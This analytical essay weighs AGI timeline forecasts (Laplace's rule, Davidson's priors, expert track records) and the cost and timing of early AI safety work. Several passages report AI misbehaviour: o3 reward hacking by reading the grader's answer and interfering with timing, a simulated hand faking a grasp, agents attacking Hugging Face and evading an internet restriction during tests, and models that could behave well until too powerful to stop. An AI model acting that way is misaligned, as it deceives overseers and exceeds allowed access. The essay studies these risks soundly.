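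The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with monthly trials. After 70 years, trial length makes almost no difference, and both versions give about 12 percent for the next ten.

### Davidson's refinement

Davidson kept most of Laplace's method but replaced the starting guess with a more sensible one. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*, the chance in the next year after *n* years without success is 1 in (*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies this formula to the ten years after 1956 and to the ten years that follow 70 years without success.

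| Chance of AGI in the first year | AGI within ten years, from 1956 | AGI within ten years, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Davidson's best guess for the first year was 1 in 300, and he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. He based this on four groups of past cases:

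- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Adjusting for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gets about 1 in 300.
- **Other transformative technologies now under development.** If the method gave all of them a high chance, it would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone expects. This suggests a ceiling of about 1 in 100.
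- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two in history, he gets a ceiling of about 1 in 130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** About 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones is solved each year. These are his best data, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He considers all four arguments weak, and says that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

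The table also shows that past failures matter little when the opening guess is low. With an opening guess of 1 in 300, 70 years without AGI reduce the ten-year chance only from 3.2 to 2.6 percent. Anyone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised that it has already taken 70 years. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5 percent for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

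Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore also defined trials by growth in the total work of AI researchers and by growth in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing quickly, so each year counted as more than one trial. In 2021 his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent counting years, 8 percent counting researchers' work and 15 percent counting computation. He combined these, with some allowance for AGI being impossible, into an estimate of 8 percent, and found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The probability of superintelligence by 2036 would be lower, because it is harder to achieve.

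A skeptic could start counting failures earlier, since people have always tried to save themselves work. Starting in 5000 BC, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives only a 0.2 percent chance by 2036. But that counts a Bronze Age year as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the chance rose to 3.1 percent, close to the 4.2 percent he gets by starting in 1956.

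A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, objects that AGI has no "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. AGI research does not in fact consist of separate yearly trials, but Davidson replies that his results depend more on the inputs than on that assumption. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades the two models agreed to within a factor of two.

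More seriously, the method ignores everything people know about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Lowering them for that reason is much harder to defend in 2026.

### Which past cases are the right comparison?

A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate the odds of an event, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that no class is ever clearly correct. An insurer can group drivers by city or by age and get similar accident rates, but for a unique event the choice depends on the analyst's intuition. The paper is about estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but the same problem affects forecasts of when superintelligence will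 arrive. It also affects skeptics' arguments, because choosing "failed AI forecasts" as the class is a matter of intuition too.

Past failed predictions provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the cleaned database of 65 predictions, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People who share assumptions tend to make the same mistake, so their failures don't count as separate tests. Cautious forecasts are also left out of the count. In 1977 McCarthy guessed that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that nobody quotes it as a failed prediction.

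Technology forecasts in general would make a larger reference class, but Open Philanthropy's review found too little usable evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

A third possible class is experts who denied that something was possible shortly before it happened. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, gives the best-known list for AI:

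- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later.
- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the remark and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one.

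Yudkowsky explains such mistakes by saying that experts judge how far off a technology is by how hard it feels to build with the tools and ideas they have. It feels impossibly hard until someone finds the missing idea. Most experts are also outside the leading group, so they may keep saying "fifty years" after that group knows better. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, but argues that they would have said so in either case.

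If he is right, Bayes' rule applies to denials exactly as it does to announcements. A statement that experts make about equally often whether a breakthrough is near or far should barely change anyone's mind.

His cases, however, are chosen as selectively as the skeptics' collection of failed AI predictions. They come from breakthroughs that happened and leave out experts who correctly dismissed something, such as the physicists who rejected cold fusion claims in 1989. They are also weaker than they appear. Wright was talking to his brother, not publishing a forecast. Fermi left a 10 percent chance that he was wrong, and forecasts made with that much doubt should be wrong one time in ten. Rutherford was right about the methods of his time, much as Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s.

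Recent denials about AI itself are a closer comparison. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recounts how Pinker, a psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more intelligent, and how the next models did so each time. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. That is a fair reply to Pinker, but it doesn't show that the limit lies above superintelligence. Forecasters of AI have recently erred in both directions, so neither a list of failed denials nor a list of failed promises is representative.

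The title of Yudkowsky's essay comes from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He expects no such signal for AGI, because people will be able to explain away any achievement short of AGI itself.

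At a conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to see what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50 and 60 percent. Within months they reached about 70, so the forecast still held but had lost much of its margin. Yudkowsky's question is a good one for anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away, and it is just as good to ask people who are sure that AGI is near what AI *will* do within two years.

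A commenter on the essay uses a 20-sided die to explain why AI might always seem twenty years away. Someone rolling until the die shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, no matter how many have already failed. A forecast that never changes can therefore be reasonable, but only if the chance of success is known. When it is unknown, each failure is a reason to lower the estimate, and the expected wait should grow. By Laplace's rule, the median wait after 70 years of failure is 71 more years, which gives a date of 2097. Forecasters who say "twenty years" in 2026 therefore need evidence that AI is closer than the field's age alone would suggest.

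### How strong does the evidence have to be?

The priors determine how strong "extraordinary" evidence must be. To raise a 12 percent chance to 50 percent, the evidence has to be about 7 times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as it is otherwise. From 2.6 percent, it has to be about 37 times as likely. Ordinary evidence can fall in this range. If a medical test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy people, a positive result is 18 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't.

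In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but denies that the forecast that AI will transform the world within a few decades needs unusually strong evidence. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he says that calculations like Davidson's are mainly useful for rebutting the idea of "a giant burden of proof". He adds that extending the long-run trend in economic growth also implies a new era of growth this century.

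The arithmetic supports Karnofsky about decades but the skeptics about next year, because the same priors give AGI between a 1 in 72 and a 1 in 370 chance in any single year. Reaching even odds for 2027 requires evidence that is between 71 and 369 times as likely if AGI is about to arrive as if it is not, and superintelligence requires stronger evidence still. AI Futures' forecasters put the chance of something close to superintelligence before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, so they have to claim evidence of roughly that strength.

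Today's evidence is better than it was in the 1960s. The founders had only a few narrow programs, which they probably could have built whether AGI was twenty years away or two hundred, and they had no measure of how fast AI was improving. Forecasters now have years of such measurements. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one general factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. A model that improves at one thing therefore tends to improve at others.

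It is hard to say how much this should move the odds. If, to pick an arbitrary number, the evidence of 2026 is ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off, a person who starts from Laplace's 12 percent should then put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 58 percent, while a person who starts from 2.6 percent should put it at 21 percent. So two people can agree completely about what AI has done and still disagree about whether AGI will probably arrive by 2036.

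The skeptic can reasonably argue for less than ten. If one factor explains most of the differences between models, then rising scores on twenty tests are much closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. Yudkowsky, who is no skeptic, also argues that the first impressive things AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so each success is partly evidence that the task was easier than it looked. People mainly learned from Deep Blue's victory that chess was easier than they had thought. They may have learned something similar from the proofs of 2026 about mathematics that a computer can check, though this explanation becomes less convincing with every new field in which AI does well.

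A skeptic who wants to justify a probability much lower than these priors needs an argument about AI itself. Davidson's formula gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of AGI by 2036 only if one starts from the belief, in 1956, that developing AGI would probably take about 10,000 years.

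## Is early safety work justified when the date is unknown?

Forecasters disagree so widely about when AGI will arrive that anyone who waits for a clear date before preparing may start too late. Early safety work means researching and preparing for the dangers of superintelligence before anyone knows when it will arrive. Most of it addresses the possibility that a system far more capable than people will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, and that they will be unable to stop it.

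### The Mars comparison

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case against early safety work in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, but nobody could usefully work on the problem now. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng applied the Mars comparison to superintelligence by name.

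Ng claimed both that dangerous AI is very far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. A participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of his remarks, pointed out that he had picked a problem on which early work is obviously absurd. The discussion also mentions Yann LeCun's milder position that people should talk about the dangers of human-level AI but not act on them yet.

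Scott Alexander published an argument for starting at once in the same year. It has five premises:

1. If humanity doesn't destroy itself, it will eventually build human-level AI.
2. Progress will then continue until AI is far above human level.
3. Such AI will eventually be so powerful that human survival depends on its goals matching ours.
4. Useful research on this problem is possible now.
5. People should probably start now, because waiting until the need is obvious would be unwise.

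Alexander was more than 95 percent confident in each of the first three premises and about 50 percent confident in each of the last two. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is between 21 and 25 percent. None of them includes a date, so someone who thinks AGI is a century away can accept the whole argument.

Alexander's readers mostly doubted the fourth premise. They suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box. Alexander replied that some problems affect very broad classes of machine, so researchers can study them without knowing the design. He gave the example of systems that learn by maximizing a reward. Once capable enough, such a system may get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal than by doing the task. Similarly, people given a button that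 stimulates certain regions of their brain through electrodes press it as often as they can.

For the fifth premise, he argued that tests on weak systems could mislead, because a system might behave well only until it had the power to do otherwise. He also worried that the step from human level to superintelligence might take only days or months, but he now expects it to be slower. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 25 percent chance that it will take under a year, and a 50 percent chance that it will take under four, to get from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields.

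The third premise is probably less than 95 percent likely to be true. One reader objected that overpowering humanity would take more than hard thinking, because success in human affairs depends heavily on luck.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He also found the Mars comparison misleading, because no one is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

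Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had made a related point in 2016, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had surveyed his colleagues, and 67.5 percent of them put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Etzioni called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell was worried even though he, too, had put it more than 25 years away. He and Dafoe noted that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change.

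These replies show that a distant danger can justify work now, but they don't address Ng's other claim, that nobody knew what work to do. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path, and engineers could test ways to deflect it. In 2015, by contrast, nobody knew how a superintelligence would be designed or whether research on existing systems would apply to it.

### Which input decides the result?

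An invented research program shows how much each of these doubts matters. Suppose it costs $1 billion, and count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of lives saved is

8 billion × chance that human-level AI arrives within ten years × chance that it then kills everyone × share of that risk the program removes

This estimate uses the 12 percent chance of arrival that Laplace's rule gives and a 5 percent chance of disaster, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites as the median expert's probability of an extremely bad outcome. The 5 percent is generous, because an outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone. The share of the risk that the program removes, 0.1 percent, is a pure guess. With these inputs, the program saves 48,000 lives on average, at about $21,000 each. The table changes one input at a time.

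| Input | Low value | Cost per life | High value | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within ten years | 2.6% | $96,000 | 50% | $5,000 |
| It then kills everyone | 1% | $104,000 | 18% | $5,800 |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.0001% | $21 million | 1% | $2,100 |

The 18 percent is the average answer in another survey that the 2022 paper cites. The paper also gives Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 percent for a catastrophe from unaligned AI this century. That figure doesn't belong in the second row because it already accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives, and multiplying it by a chance of arrival would count that uncertainty twice.

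US government agencies support safety rules that cost up to about $13 million per life saved. By that standard, the program is worthwhile in every case in the table except those where it removes almost none of the risk. The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and the program matches or beats them only at the most favorable values.

The date matters less than how much the program would help. Raising the chance of arrival from 2.6 to 50 percent changes the cost per life saved by a factor of 19, while the range of guesses about the program's effect changes it by a factor of 10,000. No survey or track record narrows that range much, and the true effect could be negative if the research helped someone build a dangerous system sooner. Ng's strongest point was therefore his doubt about whether the work would help, rather than his estimate of hundreds of years, unless he was nearly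 certain of that estimate.

The less a program costs, the less risk it has to remove to match the malaria charities. The $1 billion program has to remove about 0.42 percent of the risk. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy had given the field around $7.5 million by October 2016. Spending on that scale has to remove only about 0.003 percent. The calculation leaves out any benefit if AI arrives after the ten years, so it somewhat understates the value of early work.

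### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Critics often compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can name enough victims that the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. Most people conclude that something is wrong with a calculation that favors paying.

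Some arguments for reducing the risk of extinction depend on multiplying a tiny change in probability by a huge number of lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. By that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But nobody can tell whether a grant lowers the risk by that much, raises it by the same amount or does nothing.

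Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had himself criticized arguments of this kind. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why he thought the case for AI was different. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He wrote that being unable to prove a probability is tiny is no reason to call it large, but that his estimate came from a year of investigation that could have lowered it. He would have gone below 10 percent if, for example, his technical advisers had found many more unsolved problems in the way. He also gave low probabilities elsewhere, such as 5 percent or less for meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

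This is a good answer about the arrival of AI, but a less complete one about whether a grant would help, since Karnofsky had no comparable investigation to support that probability. An effort also doesn't become a case of Pascal's mugging just because each person's contribution is small. Voters collectively decide elections, even though a single voter almost never does. The comparison is fair only if the whole field would still have a negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe.

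There is also a reason to doubt the astronomical totals. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presents a simple model in which reducing the risk of extinction has a value that is large but not overwhelming. A basic model of this kind assumes that every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

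*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six, this comes to 5*v*. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 6*v*, a gain of one century. If *r* is one in a hundred, the gain is the same, from 99*v* to 100*v*. People who survive this century's dangers still face the next century's, so saving them once doesn't secure the distant future. A figure like Bostrom's requires assuming that the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. A well-controlled superintelligence might bring that about, but this is another speculative premise. The $1 billion example doesn't need that assumption, because it counts only people alive today.

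### Present harms and precaution

Ng thought job losses were the bigger worry, and in 2017 he said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the problem of displaced workers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews similarly worried that a movement that did a great deal for the world's poorest people was turning to speculation about a technology that did not exist.

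Money and careers are limited, so at some scale work on future AI risk does compete with work on present harms. The competition was small in 2015, when Alexander complained that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk. Competition for attention is harder to measure, but in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential dangers from AI made people more worried about those dangers without making them less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the claim that one concern drives out the other among the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who can pass only a few technology laws a year.

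Supporters of safety work sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids any action that might cause grave harm until someone shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this principle forbids every option. For example, it forbids approving a new drug that might hurt patients, but it also forbids refusing approval, because that might hurt patients whom the drug would have saved. Likewise, building a superintelligence might kill people, but not building it might leave diseases uncured, and if careful developers stop, a careless one might build it first.

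Sunstein does defend a narrower rule. When one option has a far worse possible outcome than the others and nobody can give reliable probabilities, it can make sense to avoid that outcome, provided that doing so doesn't cost too much or create equally serious dangers. Most AI safety research easily meets these conditions. A ban on developing more capable AI would have to meet them too, and its costs would be far larger.

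### Which work should wait?

Even if safety work is worthwhile, it might be better to do it later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord gives one general reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form. A researcher may spend a decade on the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway.

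Four considerations favor starting early. Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organizations are useful for longer if people build them early. Recruiting compounds, and Ord thought that one hour of it could bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in order, as a builder has to finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people at the end doesn't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this last consideration, since the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

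He guessed that specific technical research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while recruiting or setting a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He was assuming that AI of roughly human level was 25 to 35 years away. A nearer date changes the balance. Suppose that research on a particular danger is worth 10 units when researchers can see the relevant systems clearly, 1 unit when they can't, and nothing once it is too late:

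| | Human-level AI within ten years | Human-level AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Do the research now | 10 | 1 |
| Do it in ten years | 0 | 10 |

If the chance of human-level AI within ten years is 12 percent, research now is worth 2.1 units on average and waiting is worth 8.8. The two are equal at about 47 percent. By this arithmetic, someone who trusts only the historical priors should mostly train people and save money, while someone who accepts AI Futures' dates should do the specific research immediately. The model exaggerates this contrast because each of the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the hundredth, so some specific research is worthwhile even at 12 percent.

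The same considerations sort other kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Best time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training researchers and founding institutes | Early | People can move to whatever problem turns out to matter |
| Deciding which dangers deserve attention | Early | A wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it lasts |
| Theory that builds up over many steps | Fairly early | Later steps depend on earlier ones |
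| Agreements between governments | Early to draft, later to fix in detail | Negotiation is slow, but the details depend on the technology |
| Testing a model for dangerous behavior | When the model exists | Its faults may be unlike those of earlier models |
| Detailed technical rules | Late | Early rules may regulate the wrong thing |

Anyone who plans to wait also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will come without a fire alarm, and a researcher who hasn't said in advance what would count as a signal can explain away each new result. A usable rule would be "begin when AI can do a week of skilled work unaided" rather than "begin when AGI is close."

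### A bet placed in 2016

Open Philanthropy had to make this decision with very little evidence. To prepare, Karnofsky had Muehlhauser study the history of failed AI forecasts. Karnofsky accepted that the field had gone through at least one period of serious overconfidence, and that his organization might well have believed the forecasts made then. He discounted what enthusiastic researchers told him, but did not think the failures before the mid-1970s justified ignoring a 10 percent chance.

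In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky calls safety work important and neglected, but says his biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could make progress on it. He used to think AI methods would change so much that present technical work would become irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because this objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, since its methods are then more likely to resemble current ones. He also came to think some problems were worth studying whatever the date.

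He had many reservations. The work might be futile, and advisers who were also friends might be reinforcing one another's views. Publicity might prompt regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers outside its circle, including likely critics, and had held 25 of them when he wrote. He met fewer strong skeptics than he expected, though a few prominent researchers he suspected were skeptical declined to talk.

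Ten of the 20 years have passed. An estimate of "at least 10 percent" looks cautious in 2026, when the latest survey of AI researchers gives a median date of 2042 even for the demanding HLMI standard. Much of the later criticism is that Open Philanthropy was too slow to see this. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky argues that as late as 2020 it relied on Ajeya Cotra's median date of about 2050, and that it based its funding on this date and on low estimates of the danger. He compares Open Philanthropy to an expert in an expensive suit who tells passengers on a sinking ship that it has a 10 percent chance of sinking within a week.

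People with inside knowledge disputed this. One replied that most of the money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at earlier dates and greater dangers, because the staff thought they could help most there. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, since it depends on why staff approved each grant. Yudkowsky's own record on dates isn't established yet either, because his 2017 even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030 is still open.

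By Ord's reasoning, early funding is not a mistake if the forecast behind it is 15 years too late, but the money will go to the wrong mix of projects. A funder who expects AGI in 2050 will pay for doctoral students and new institutes, while one who expects it in 2032 will put more into tools that companies can use right away.

### What did the early work produce?

The most visible result of early safety work was the people it attracted. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews withdraws his 2015 criticism and describes what three people he met at a conference that year did next. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what individual parts of a neural network do, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research. This fits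 Ord's view that early effort is best spent on people who can later work on whatever matters.

Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and he chose three people who succeeded. He is careful to concede only that they were right that AI would matter enormously, which does not show that their work has made it safer.

Early researchers identified some real problems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark, described how a system might "hack" its reward by satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done this. In one case, when asked to write a faster program, it found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Alexander's warning about reward held up well, although o3 did nothing as extreme as seizing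 the world's computers. Another of his examples, paradoxes in decision theory such as Pascal's Wager, has had little visible influence on how companies train or test models.

Training from human feedback is probably the most widely used result. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described the modern form in 2017:

1. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behavior and picks the better one.
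2. A second network learns to predict such choices.
3. The AI trains to behave in ways that the second network scores highly.
4. The person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

A simulated robot learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in a formula. OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed later that year.

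The method makes models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse or dangerous instructions, but it also rewards whatever looks good to the judge. In one early experiment, a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This weakness will matter more as AI does work that people can't check.

Critics accuse safety researchers of speeding up the race they feared, because the method turned erratic text generators into products that people would pay for. Christiano has replied that other people would soon have found similar methods, and that holding this one back would have hidden what models could do until a more sudden jump later. The reply is plausible, since companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. But if others would have invented the method within a year or two,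 its safety benefits would also have arrived by then, so the researchers deserve less credit as well as less blame.

The charge is harder to answer for institutions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, partly to gain influence over its approach to safety. Amodei and Olah, two of the three technical advisers Karnofsky relied on most in 2016, later helped found Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. Its founders argue that since someone will be at the frontier anyway, cautious developers should be there too. Whether Anthropic's presence there has lowered the total risk depends on how fast other developers would have moved without it, which nobody can observe.

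Olah's field, interpretability, has attracted less of this criticism because it is less useful for making models more capable. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns inside one of its models that corresponded to recognizable concepts. Strengthening the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model claim to be the bridge. The following year Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. The successful teams could search the training data too, so the test doesn't show how much interpretability itself helped. Also in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind cut back their work on the field's most popular technique after simpler ones did better at detecting harmful requests. Interpretability can now help investigators but not certify that a model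 is safe.

These successes came mostly from research on working neural networks, done within about ten years of the systems that now use it. That timing fits Ord's warning about nearsightedness. It also counters Ng's argument, because the useful work began only a year or two after 2015.

### Research and restraint

Slowing AI down requires a much stronger case than studying it. A grant that achieves nothing wastes only money, while a pause also delays any benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points.

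In the earlier example, the chance of extinction from AI within ten years was 12 percent of 5 percent, or 0.6 percent. To be justified, a pause would have to remove 12.5 percent of that risk, while the $1 billion research program had to remove only 0.42 percent of it. With the table's higher values of 50 and 18 percent, the risk is 9 percent, and a pause would have to remove less than 1 percent of it. Much of the case for a pause therefore depends on the date, while the case for modest research funding holds across a wide range of dates.

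A pause also has to work, and if one company stops while its rivals continue, the main effect may be to change who leads. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that regulation would drive research underground or abroad while slowing systems that posed little danger. His concern about slowing low-risk systems is less convincing now, but regulation could still drive research underground or abroad.

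Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like other technologies, would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI. They would strengthen defenses that limit damage from any cause, such as computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because this concentrates power and leaves society dependent on those companies making no mistakes. Their measures are useful whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, which is an advantage when nobody knows the date. But people can't recover from extinction, so anyone who thinks it has even a few percent chance of happening will also want some effort to prevent it.

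In September 2026, AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other steps need competitors and governments to agree, and President Trump said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Outside evaluators cost little and don't delay development by themselves, so they are more like research than a slowdown.

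The pauses so far have been responses to observed behavior, not to forecasts. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in summer 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and stopped more in September after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. This approach avoids the dispute over dates, and a company can decide in advance which behavior will trigger a pause and what would let training resume. It fails if a system behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, as Alexander feared. Detecting such a system would take tools that tell a safe model from one that only appears safe, and researchers have to develop those tools before the model exists.
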